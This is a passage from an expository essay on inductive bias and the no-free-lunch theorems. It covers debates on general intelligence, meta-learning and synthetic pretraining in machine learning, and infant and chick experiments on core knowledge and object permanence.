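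Wolpert called the book "written in jello" and "fatally informal and imprecise", as quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Icons of ID* (2004). Wolpert and the biologist Allen Orr also argued that evolution is more complicated than a search for the fittest genotype. This reply is weaker, because the theorem has a version for fitness functions that change over time, and Häggström considers it easy to devise one for species that evolve together. Wolpert and Macready's result about champions does not help either, because species do not nominate champions. In 2011 Eric Holloway, writing on the pro-design site Uncommon Descent, took the reply as a concession that the theorem applies to simple models of evolution, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Criticisms of Dembski's No Free Lunch go unnoticed . . . again and again* (2011). Häggström's objection avoids this problem because clustering defeats the argument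 even in the simplest model.

### The dispute over general intelligence

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet used the theorems to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which an AI would rapidly improve itself. He reasoned that if no method beats chance over all possible problems, then intelligence is always specialised, and ours is specialised for human life. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, replied that universes without order dominate this average, whereas ours is highly ordered, so a mind suited to this order could be effective at a very wide range of tasks.

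Yudkowsky's reply is enough to show that the theorems alone set no limit on how many real tasks one learner can master. But the world's order alone does not show that a single bias suits all those tasks, for the reason Wolpert gave about non-uniform distributions. Showing that would require finding out what the tasks have in common.

The dispute resumed in December 2025, when the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025), he called people's sense of being general "simply an illusion" and gave chess as an example of something humans do badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis granted that, because of the no-free-lunch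 theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he said that a general system is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains and AI foundation models are approximately such systems.

A system that can compute any function can't necessarily infer it from examples. A computer can run both the rule x and the cubic rule in the number puzzle, but that doesn't help it decide which one produced the three known values. If it were given all nineteen values, it could store them, but it would have nothing left to predict. For any program that predicts endless sequences, Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence whose pattern the program never learns. Hassabis's claim is therefore plausible about what brains can compute with enough memory, but too strong if it means that one program could learn to predict every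 computable pattern. The claim doesn't need to be that strong to answer LeCun, since a system could fail on Putnam's sequences and still master science, engineering and chess.

Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues developed the case against generality in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and so handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots", they write. Brains do handle only a tiny fraction of possible functions, but we can infer little from that about how useful they are. Photographs are also a tiny fraction of possible images, and a system that handled photographs well would be little less useful for failing on television static.

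The paper uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against definitions of artificial general intelligence that cover every computable task. It restates the theorem in terms of energy. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks can devote almost none to each, so a system with fewer tasks should do better. This assumes that work on one task does not help with another. But someone who learns arithmetic can use it in accounting, carpentry and physics without relearning it for each. How much a general system loses to specialists therefore depends on how much their tasks share, which the theorem does not address.

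Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and also do useful things that people cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This goal also depends on the choice of tasks, since adaptability would not help on a uniform sample of all possible functions. Because the goal is limited to important tasks, it relies on the same fact that Yudkowsky used against Chollet, that the problems worth solving are not a random sample of all possible problems.

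## From 2000: biases learned from many tasks, by training and by evolution

Learning theory doesn't explain where suitable classes of rules come from. Learners may acquire them from earlier problems. Animals may have done so through natural selection, and since about 2000 researchers have worked out how machines can do it too. A 1987 simulation had already shown how evolution can supply part of a solution and learning the rest.

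### Learning that guides evolution

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, imagined an organism whose brain has 20 possible connections. Only one combination of connections helps it reproduce, and a brain with 19 of the 20 right is no better than one with none right. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 sets the connection correctly, a 0 sets it wrongly, and a ? leaves a switch that the organism can change during its life. The organism learns by trying random switch settings, and stops if it finds the good combination.

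*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) summarises the numbers. Each generation has 1,000 organisms, and each organism makes up to 1,000 attempts. At the start, half of the genes are ?s, a quarter are 1s and a quarter are 0s. A single 0 makes success impossible, and only about three of the first thousand organisms have no 0s. If one of these has ten 1s and ten ?s, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/1,024, so the organism has a 62% chance of finding the good combination in its lifetime. Organisms that succeed earlier are more likely to become parents. After about 20 generations, the 0s have disappeared and the genes are about 55% 1s and 45% ?s.

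Without learning, the simulated evolution never solved the problem. Only about one in a million random strings of 1s and 0s is right, and if an organism had the right string, mating with a different partner would probably break it up in the offspring. Learning helps because organisms with only some of the right genes can succeed. They do not pass on what they learned, but they pass on the genes that made it easy to learn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Houghton got a similar effect without learning, by letting organisms in groups of four make up for one another's wrong genes.

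The result is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem for search. The good combination could be any of 2^20, or about a million, and this class of problems is closed under permutation, so all searches need the same average number of tests. Twenty generations contain only 20,000 organisms, but they can make up to 20 million attempts, about 19 for every possible brain. Learning therefore reduces the number of organisms needed, but not the number of attempts. This still saves a lot of time and energy, because an attempt takes much less of both than producing a new organism.

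Hinton and Nowlan thought that the ?s survived because an organism with only a few open switches sets them correctly almost at once, which leaves little pressure to fix them genetically. This can be only part of the explanation, because at the frequencies Houghton gives, an organism still has about nine open switches and needs an average of 512 attempts. Hinton and Nowlan also pointed out that their organism needs the ability to recognise success, which has to evolve first. Their example was deliberately extreme, and they thought the effect would matter little if evolution could already improve brains in small steps.

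The human genome is also too small to specify every connection in the brain. At two bits per base pair, it can hold about six billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections among some 86 billion neurons, and identifying one neuron takes about 36 bits, so a complete wiring list would be several hundred thousand times too long. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck. A genome has to contain compact rules for growing a brain, which favours regular wiring. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* had made a related point in 1990, that genes specify coarse features of a nervous system and experience refines them. In 2024 Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, compressed the connections of trained artificial networks by several orders of magnitude to imitate the bottleneck. The rebuilt networks could perform nearly as well as the originals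 before any further training, and on complex problems they also adapted better to new tasks. This suggests that a tight limit on innate wiring can itself be a useful bias, because it removes details that matter for only one task.

### Baxter's bound

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, treated the choice of a bias as a learning problem. The learner starts with a family of rule classes rather than a single class. It samples n tasks at random from a fixed distribution, receives m examples of each, and chooses the class whose best rules for those tasks have the lowest average error on the examples. The choice is good if the class also contains accurate rules for new tasks from the same distribution.

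In the number puzzle, the family could consist of two classes, the lines and the x³ − 4x² family. A line agrees with a member of the other class on at most three inputs, so four examples from a single task are enough to tell which class is right. If every target comes from the same class, the learner chooses that class and then needs only two examples to identify each new target. Unlike the strict line-fitter, this learner gets its bias from the tasks it is given.

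Baxter applied the model to neural networks that share features across tasks. Suppose that the shared part of the network has W adjustable weights and turns each input into k features. Each task then adds k + 1 weights of its own to combine the features into a prediction. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to

k + 1 + W/n.

The n tasks divide the cost of learning the shared weights between them, but each task has to pay for its own. With 10 features and 10,000 shared weights, the formula gives these values:

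| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,011 | 10,011 |
| 10 | 1,011 | 10,110 |
| 100 | 111 | 11,100 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 120,000 |

Only the ratios are meaningful, because the full bound includes large constants. In Baxter's general theorem, one factor is 25,600 if the estimated error must be within 0.1 of the true one. The table also applies only to the tasks in the sample. To guarantee that the features will suit new tasks, the number of tasks must grow in proportion to W, so we would need on the order of 10,000 of them. After that, a new task takes about 11 examples instead of 10,011, ignoring the constants.

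Baxter and Peter Bartlett tested a related idea on handwriting. They trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others. The measure is a machine version of the sense of similarity that Quine thought animals inherit, except that we know which tasks produced it.

The theorem does not guarantee that the family contains a good class. Baxter called the choice of family the learner's "hyper-bias". If the family contains only the class of all functions, the learner cannot acquire a bias, however many tasks it sees. Baxter argued that a hyper-bias is often much easier to choose than a bias, because the designer only has to assume that some set of shared features exists, and the learner can then find them. The guarantee also assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones, and it covers only average performance across tasks, so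 a learned bias can still fail badly on a few of them.

### Putting a chosen bias into a network

Many current methods learn a starting point instead of a class. Ordinary training starts a neural network with random weights and adjusts them after each example. Meta-learning, which uses many past tasks to improve how a learner handles new ones, can add a second loop around this process. The inner loop trains the network on one task, and the outer loop changes the starting weights so that the inner loop works better on later tasks.

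McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used two such loops to give a network a bias they had chosen. They began with a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. One such rule allows one or more copies of AB, which gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Adapting earlier work by Yang and Piantadosi, they built the rules from a few operations, such as joining or repeating strings, and gave more weight to rules that used fewer operations.

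In each round, the outer loop drew a language from this prior and made a temporary copy of the network. The inner loop trained the copy on some of the language's strings. The outer loop then tested the copy on other strings from the same language, and adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy, trained in the same way, would make fewer errors.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the meta-trained network on 56 formal languages that they had left out of meta-training. An ordinary network with the same architecture needed about ten times as many examples as Yang and Piantadosi's program, which applies Bayes's rule to explicit descriptions of languages. The meta-trained network nearly matched the program. It took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the program took between one minute and seven days.

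This shows that the network acquired the bias, but the researchers had chosen both the bias and languages that suited it. As a harder test, they trained both networks on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. With all the text, the meta-trained network scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75, a difference of 0.4%. The largest gain came with a small network and one thirty-second of the text, where the scores were 51.2 and 57.4, a difference of 11%. As with the mixed prior in the number puzzle, a soft bias can help when examples are scarce and do little harm when they are plentiful.

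The gains in grammar came mostly from sentences with repeated structure, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", whose repetition is similar to that built into the prior. On one test of grammar, the advantage disappeared when McCoy and Griffiths left these sentences out.

It is less clear that the network learned a prior over languages. Goodale and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that meta-training on a single formal language can help as much as meta-training on 5,000, provided that training on that language promotes useful mechanisms, such as counters. On this account, the network acquires reusable mechanisms, and the distribution of training languages matters less. These mechanisms could also help with data that look nothing like the training languages.

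### Networks trained on synthetic tables

Once trained, a prior-data fitted network needs no inner loop. It reads a whole training set as input and predicts new cases without changing its weights. Its designers write a program that generates random data sets, then train the network to predict hidden parts of each one from the rest. As *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the network learns to approximate the predictions that Bayes's rule would give if the generating program were the prior.

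For the number puzzle, training such a network half on lines and half on arbitrary functions would give it the soft bias of the mixed prior. If the x³ − 4x² family replaced the lines, the same training method would make the network prefer that family, so the choice of tasks determines the bias.

The best-known network of this kind is TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues published in its current general form in 2025. It predicts missing entries in tables, such as a diagnosis from a patient's other measurements. Its training data came from structural causal models, in which each quantity depends on its causes and on chance. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports about 130 million synthetic data sets. According to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), the training data are purely synthetic, and the latest versions are 3 and 3.5.

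Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the newest version, released in September. This version accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns, up from 10,000 rows and 500 columns in the 2025 version. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real data sets, its most accurate variant ranks first among 89 methods. That variant beats the best method without such pretraining in 96% of comparisons, and the best rival pretrained network in 57%.

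A network trained only on synthetic tables beats methods that engineers tuned on the real ones, which is strong evidence that real tables have a lot in common with tables generated by random causes and effects. But on BeyondArena, a more varied benchmark, tuned conventional networks still do best on the largest tables, and on tables where the test cases come from a later period or from a new group, such as another hospital. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these methods on later periods and new groups.

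Real data also influenced TabPFN indirectly. Its designers added missing values, irrelevant columns and outliers to the synthetic tables because real tables have them. For version 3.5, Prior Labs adjusted the generator to produce more tables with many columns, grouped rows, or columns with many categories, which earlier networks had handled poorly. In Baxter's terms, people used their experience with real tables to improve the hyper-bias. The generator's exact design does not seem to be critical. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists several competing networks, including TabICL and Mitra, whose generators also use decision trees.

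### Brackets and cellular automata before English

Tables may resemble one another more than they resemble other data. A better test of whether a bias can be general is to learn it from one kind of data and use it on a very different kind. Since 2025 several groups have done this by training language models on artificial sequences before any text, a stage they call pre-pretraining.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used strings of matched brackets. In the simplest language, every bracket that opens must close, as in ((())). The language that worked best has 64 kinds of bracket, and pairs may cross, as in ([{]}). To match these brackets, a model must keep track of which ones are open and for how long, which also helps with English sentences where the verb comes long after its subject.

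A model with a billion weights that trained first on brackets and then on English reached the same accuracy on English as one trained only on English, using 33% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words), including the brackets. In smaller models, brackets worked better as a first stage than additional English text. When the researchers later disabled parts of a model, they found that parts developed for brackets were still important for English grammar.

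Not all artificial data helped. Models trained first on random strings ended up worse at English than models with no first stage, so training on just any data was not enough to produce the benefit. Strings that repeat their first half, such as 123123, did not improve the models' predictions of English either. Even the bracket languages that helped became harmful if the first stage went on too long. For the best one, 500 training steps, or about 30 million tokens, worked better than all the longer periods tested.

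Cellular automata, unlike brackets, were not designed to resemble grammar. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to the states of its neighbours. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used a 12 × 12 grid whose cells had ten possible states. For each sequence, they created a new rule by giving a small neural network random weights, then recorded the grid step by step. They discarded sequences as too predictable if an ordinary file-compression program could shrink them to half their size or less. They then trained a language model to predict the later steps of each remaining recording. Since the rule was different every time, the model had to infer it from the earlier steps.

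After 164 million tokens of this, the models trained on ordinary text. A model with three billion weights reached about 6% lower perplexity on educational web pages than one trained from scratch, and it matched that model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast. Models also improved by 4–5% on mathematical text and computer code. Training first on the automata worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, almost ten times as much data.

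The effect on reasoning tests was less consistent. With 32 attempts per problem, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. With four attempts, accuracy on BigBench-Lite, a collection of varied tasks, rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. A programming test showed no statistically significant gain.

Random programs can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues cite Bloem's finding that networks learn faster if they first train on the output of other networks with random weights, an approach inspired by the theory of universal induction. *Logic Before Language* (2026) pre-pretrains models on step-by-step logical derivations, then trains them on 100 billion tokens of web text.

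These experiments are good evidence that a single bias can help with very different kinds of data, since cellular automata and web pages share no vocabulary or subject matter. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model predicts both better by inferring a hidden process from what it has seen so far and tracking how distant parts of a sequence depend on each other. Most of the benefit came from the model's attention layers, which connect each token with earlier ones.

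The bias is not fully general. Code benefited most from simpler automata, while mathematics and web text benefited from more complex ones. People wrote almost all of the text in the later tests, so the results give little evidence about other data, such as weather station readings. As with TabPFN, knowledge of the world also influenced the choice of artificial data, because the researchers chose automata partly for producing a Zipf-like distribution of tokens, as natural data often do.

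### No free lunch for learned biases

Experience alone does not justify a bias, because the no-free-lunch theorems also apply to inferences from observed problems to unobserved ones. If a preference for lines has worked on a thousand earlier problems, expecting it to work on the next one is such an inference.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by counting. Suppose that we face N problems, each with n inputs and k possible outputs, so there are k^n possible targets for each problem. Suppose also that we learn the complete target of each of the first m problems, which is more than any real learner could hope for. The number of ways to fill in the remaining problems is

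k^((N − m)n),

and each of the k^n possible targets for the next problem appears in exactly k^((N − m − 1)n) of them. After a thousand puzzles in which the target turned out to be f(x) = x, the next puzzle could still have any of the 19^19 functions as its target, and each would be equally common in the count. The proof treats the whole series of problems as one large function, whose inputs are the problem numbers and whose outputs are the targets. The original theorem then applies to that function directly.

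Baxter's theorem remains true when targets are uniformly random, but it is not much use. A learner would almost never find a small class that fitted all its past tasks, and any such class it found by luck would do no better than chance on unseen inputs in the next task. Meta-learning works when tasks have something in common that the learner's family of classes can express. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, calls the tie between methods over all possible priors the main message of the theorems, so it is not enough to deny that targets are uniform.

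Like the original count, this one uses equal weights, which amounts to assuming that earlier cases are irrelevant to later ones. It is therefore no evidence that learned biases will fail in practice. It does rule out experience alone as the original source of a bias, because a learner needs some bias before it can learn anything from its first thousand problems.

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evolution. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range. Each day the creatures are tested on one number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number unchanged. If all 19^19 functions are equally common at the start, and the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, one creature in 6,859 survives the first three days. On the fourth day the number is new, and one in 19 of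 the remaining creatures survives, the same fraction as on the first day, so selection has not made the population better prepared for new tests.

The outcome depends entirely on the initial population, which plays the same role as a prior. If half of the first creatures compute lines and the other half compute arbitrary functions, about 95% of those alive after three days will survive the fourth. If half compute members of the x³ − 4x² family instead, most of those alive after three days will compute the cubic rule. Only about 0.3% will survive the fourth day, compared with 5% in a population that started out uniform.

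Ebtekar and colleagues reply that life did not start from a uniform population. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices, perhaps even before life began. As a result, functions that a simple circuit can compute are much more common than others. Chemistry would then have supplied the first bias, and selection could have built on it. The reply fits Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, because they gave its organisms switches and the ability to recognise success from the start.

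This is a plausible account of how evolution got started. It also completes Quine's explanation of our sense of similarity, since selection can strengthen a useful bias only if the initial variation already contains one. Like Quine's account, it does not answer Hume. It also leaves a gap, because a supply of simple functions would have helped early organisms only if the problems they faced had fairly simple solutions.

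## From 2000: core knowledge in infants as a candidate set of universal priors

If natural selection has given animals useful biases, very young animals should show them before they have had much chance to learn. The "core knowledge systems" proposed by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke are candidates for such biases. Spelke (2000) argued that infants have a few of these systems, each of which represents one kind of thing, works largely independently of the others and persists in adults. *Core knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) listed four systems and a possible fifth. Spelke's book *What Babies Know* (2022), summarised in *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024), lists six.

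| System | What it expects | A known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Bodies hold together, move on continuous paths and do not pass through one another | Infants lose track of piles of sand, and of more than about three hidden objects |
| Places | Places lie at definite distances and directions from one another | Disoriented toddlers ignore a brightly coloured wall |
| Number | Sets have approximate sizes that add and subtract | Six-month-olds cannot tell 8 dots from 12 |
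| Shape | Things of one kind, such as a kind of plant, share a form and a use | Researchers have studied this system least |
| Agents | Agents act efficiently to reach goals | Young infants show little understanding of cooperation |
| Social partners | People share experiences and form lasting bonds | Newborns attend equally to the direct gaze of a human, a monkey and a sheep |

Spelke also argues that such priors should be general. Rodents, birds and fish seem to share some of these systems with people, so the systems probably go back to distant common ancestors. Those ancestors' descendants spread into very different habitats, and a system that remained useful in all of them could only concern properties the habitats shared, such as the solidity of objects.

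Calling these systems universal priors could mean that animals have them without learning them, that they help in this world, or that every capable learner needs them. These claims are independent. For example, newborns could lack an expectation but all acquire it within months because it is so useful in this world.

### The rotating screen

Jean Piaget found that infants do not search for a fully hidden toy until about nine months, and concluded that for younger infants a hidden object no longer exists. But an infant may have to lift a cloth before reaching for the toy, so a younger infant might know where the toy is and still fail to carry out both steps. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman therefore designed a test that required only looking (*Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, 1985).

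Twenty-one infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. Once an infant's looking time had fallen by half, the experimenters stood a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen continued through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished, and then swung back to reveal the box. The infants looked longer at the impossible event (p = 0.0004), even though infants often look longer at new things and the shorter swing was the new movement. When the box stood to one side, out of the screen's path, 22 other infants showed no overall preference.

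Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that the infants might simply have preferred the familiar swing. In their model, an impossible event adds P to looking time and a possible one subtracts P. A swing that differs from the one the infant is used to adds S, and an unchanged swing subtracts S. After an infant has got used to the 180-degree swing, the model predicts that looking time at the impossible event will exceed looking time at the possible one by

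2P − 2S.

This difference was positive in the original experiment. P could be positive, meaning that impossibility surprises infants, or S could be negative, meaning that infants prefer a movement they have not finished taking in. If another group first gets used to the screen stopping at the box, the difference becomes 2P + 2S, and the average over the two groups is 2P.

Bogartz and colleagues used a design of this kind with 36 infants. They found that familiarity and novelty explained the looking times, and found no sign that impossibility mattered. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen the first event three times were more likely to prefer the familiar swing than those who had seen it seven times.

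Familiarity does not easily explain the results of the original control group, for whom the 180-degree swing was just as familiar. But those infants had looked at the box for longer before the test, about nine seconds at a time instead of three, so the two groups differed in more than the position of the box. Bogartz and colleagues, for their part, had only 12 infants in each group of their first experiment, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of impossibility.

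Later work has not settled what longer looking means. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, infants looked longer both when an object changed identity when it should not have and when they saw something new, and looking time did not distinguish the two cases. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* measured the widening of infants' pupils instead, and found that 18-month-olds spontaneously kept hidden objects in mind but 10-month-olds did not. It is still uncertain when infants first expect hidden objects to persist.

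### One doll plus one doll

In 1992 Karen Wynn used a similar method to study number. Five-month-olds saw a doll on a stage. A screen hid it, a hand placed a second doll behind the screen, and the screen dropped to reveal one doll or two. The infants looked longer at one doll. When the scene began with two dolls and a hand removed one, they looked longer at two.

The original evidence was weak. Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019) gives p = 0.046 for the first experiment and p = 0.047 for the second. The second figure comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.09. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017), in *Babies and Math*, later combined 12 studies and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. They thought journals had probably favoured positive results to a moderate degree,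 but that the effect would remain positive after correcting for this.

Even a reliable effect need not involve arithmetic. In both of Wynn's problems the wrong answer is the display the infants saw at the start, so a preference for familiar displays would produce the same result. This does not explain why infants looked longer at three dolls than at two after seeing one added to one, though they may have found three dolls more interesting. Infants might also track the total amount of stuff rather than the number of objects. Science News' *Numbers in Mind* describes a version with Lego toys by Spelke, Lisa Feigenson and Susan Carey. After one small toy was added to another, six-month-olds showed little interest in a single large toy with the same total area, although the number was wrong. They looked longer at two large toys, where the number was right but the area had doubled.

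Failures are more informative about how the object system works. Feigenson and colleagues put cookies one at a time into two boxes and let infants of 10 to 12 months crawl to either. The infants chose three cookies over two, but showed no preference for eight over four. A learner that estimated the amount of food should find eight against four the easier choice. A learner that followed each object separately, up to a limit of about three, would fail at it as the infants did. Adult rhesus monkeys chose four over three but also failed at eight against four. Infants who could add solid objects that looked like piles of sand failed with real sand, which does not hold together. These limits suggest a specific bias towards a few solid bodies rather than a general ability to keep track of things.

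### Eight dots and sixteen

Infants do respond to larger numbers, but only roughly. In *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, Xu and Spelke (2000) showed each of 16 infants pictures of either 8 dots or 16 dots until the infant lost interest, then alternated the two numbers. Twelve of the infants looked longer at the new number, and average looking times were 6.2 seconds for the new number and 4.7 for the old.

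More dots usually mean more ink or more crowding, so Xu and Spelke controlled for both. In the first series, the dots were twice as large in the 8-dot pictures, so the total inked area was equal on average, but the 16-dot pictures were more crowded. In the test pictures, crowding was equal and the total area differed. An infant who had noticed only crowding or only area therefore had no reason to prefer the new number.

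Another 16 infants showed no preference when tested with 8 and 12 dots. Infants of the same age could distinguish 16 dots from 32 but not from 24, so discrimination seems to depend on the ratio between the numbers, not the difference. The same limits appeared when infants heard sequences of sounds. Newborns need a larger ratio. They match pictures of 4 or 12 objects to the same number of syllables, but fail with 4 and 8. The system embodies the assumption that collections have a size whatever they consist of, but it represents that size only approximately. Infants seem to rely on the object system instead when there are few items, because six-month-olds failed to distinguish one dot from two, or two from three, under the same controls.

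### Helpers and hinderers

The evidence for infants' social preferences is weaker. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character that struggled to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. When offered these two, 26 of 28 infants reached for the helper. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the study with advice from Hamlin, and only 16 of 32 infants chose the helper.

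The ManyBabies consortium then ran the hill test in 37 infant laboratories. Lucca and colleagues (2025) report in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* that 49.3% of infants preferred the helper. In a comparison where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.9% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

This large study is much better evidence than the original, and it makes a strong preference for helpers that the hill test can detect unlikely at the tested ages. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find a preference, using a different scene and measuring looking instead of reaching. Spelke had already doubted that such results revealed social preferences, since an infant might look at or touch the helper because it made something interesting happen. The core systems for agents and social partners do not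 depend on a liking for helpers, so the failed replication does not refute them. It does show that a result from 28 infants can be badly misleading, and most of the classic experiments on objects and number were no larger. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) add in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that larger samples alone cannot show whether longer looking means surprise, interest, confusion or preference.

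### Chicks in a world where objects teleport

A five-month-old has already seen thousands of objects disappear and come back. *Origins of Knowledge* points out that findings from infants a few months old are compatible with early learning as well as with unlearned knowledge. Chicks can walk and search as soon as they hatch, so researchers can test them while controlling everything the chicks have seen.

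Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched eight chicks in darkness and raised each for four days with a single virtual object, to which it became attached as it would to its mother. During that time nothing hid the object. Then two virtual screens rose and the object moved behind one of them. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen. In a harder version, a screen moved in front of the object and carried it to one side, and seven of the eight still went to the correct screen.

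Another eight chicks grew up watching an object go behind one of two screens and reappear. For four of them it always came back from behind the same screen, and for the other four it always came back from behind the opposite one, as if it had teleported. The two rules were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of examples. Yet when the object stayed hidden in the test, all eight spent more time by the screen it had gone behind.

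This bias is surprisingly rigid. Suppose a learner starts with odds of a million to one that hidden objects stay put rather than always switch sides, and allows that either rule could fail one time in a hundred. Each observed switch divides those odds by 99, so after four switches the learner should favour switching by about 96 to one. A soft bias, even an extremely strong one, should therefore have disappeared on the first day.

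The chicks may have had something closer to a restriction bias, which excludes teleporting altogether. Or they may have assumed continuous motion and concluded that there were two identical objects, one behind each screen, that appeared in turn. Spelke reports that infants expect two objects when things appear alternately from behind two separate screens. On this interpretation, thousands of switches would be no evidence against permanence, and the chicks were right to search where they did. They may also just have gone where they had last seen the object. The harder version of the first experiment counts against this, but Wood and colleagues did not use it with the chicks from the teleporting world.

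All three explanations involve a bias that the chicks did not learn from the objects they saw, so the experiments are good evidence of unlearned expectations in chicks, despite the small samples. They are less direct evidence about humans, and they do not show that genes specify the expectation in detail. Before birth or hatching, the retina produces waves of activity that hold together and travel on connected paths, and Wood and colleagues suggest that these waves train the brain to expect continuous objects. If so, the waves prepare the brain for objects much as training on cellular automata prepares language models for text. The genome would then need to encode only the process that generates the waves, which is consistent with the genomic bottleneck.

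Experience still affects these abilities. Chicks that grow up with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

### What the biases cost

The teleporting world is a small example of the no-free-lunch theorems. A learner with no preference between the two rules would have learned to go to the opposite screen after a few examples, while the chicks kept going to the wrong screen. The chicks' bias is useful outside the laboratory because objects there do not teleport.

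Other core systems also lead to errors. If a toddler sees someone hide a toy in a corner of a rectangular room and is then turned around until disoriented, the toddler uses the lengths and positions of the walls to search for it. Diagonally opposite corners match in these respects, so the toddler picks the wrong one about half the time, even if a coloured wall would distinguish the two corners. Rats make the same mistake. The bias makes toddlers and rats ignore useful information here, but it would help wherever the layout of the ground is more permanent than its colours.

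Spelke's argument from shared ancestry therefore supports only a limited universality. Guppies, rats and people live in different habitats, but all deal with medium-sized objects on one planet. The biases they share are little evidence about which biases would suit learning about particles, markets or the meanings of words. Even at a familiar scale, the object system handles sand poorly, and presumably smoke too.

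### Learning physics from video

Studies of infants and chicks cannot show whether a learner needs such biases from the start, because researchers cannot remove the biases. Machine learning allows a partial test, because researchers can train a network with no built-in concept of objects and see whether it learns to expect them.

In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, Piloto and colleagues (2022) gave their network, PLATO, computer-generated videos with masks that marked which pixels belonged to which object. PLATO learned to predict how each object would move. They then showed it matched pairs of possible and impossible events and used its prediction error as a measure of surprise. The error was larger for impossible events on all five principles tested, including permanence, solidity and continuity, and this effect appeared after as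 little as 28 hours of video. Similar networks that predicted the whole scene without separating it into objects did much worse on the same data.

PLATO's designers gave it only the division of the scene into objects, so it still had to learn that objects persist and are solid. The comparison shows that this division is very useful when data are limited. It cannot show that designers must supply the division, because a different network, or the same one trained on more video, might have learned as much without it.

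*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido et al., 2025) tested V-JEPA, a network with no built-in concept of objects. It was trained on ordinary videos with parts missing, and it predicted a learned, more abstract description of those parts rather than their pixels. On IntPhys, a set of matched possible and impossible videos, it identified the impossible one 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a version trained on only a week of video did better than chance. On a different benchmark with filmed scenes, its accuracy was only 62%, and it was better at permanence and continuity than at solidity and collisions.

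This is strong evidence that a learner can acquire an expectation of permanence without starting with a system for objects. It does not show that prediction alone is enough, because networks that predicted the missing pixels also learned from natural video but scored close to chance. As with sparse coding and principal components, similar data led to different results because the learners had different biases. V-JEPA's bias towards the predictable aspects of a scene is much more general than a prior for solid bodies.

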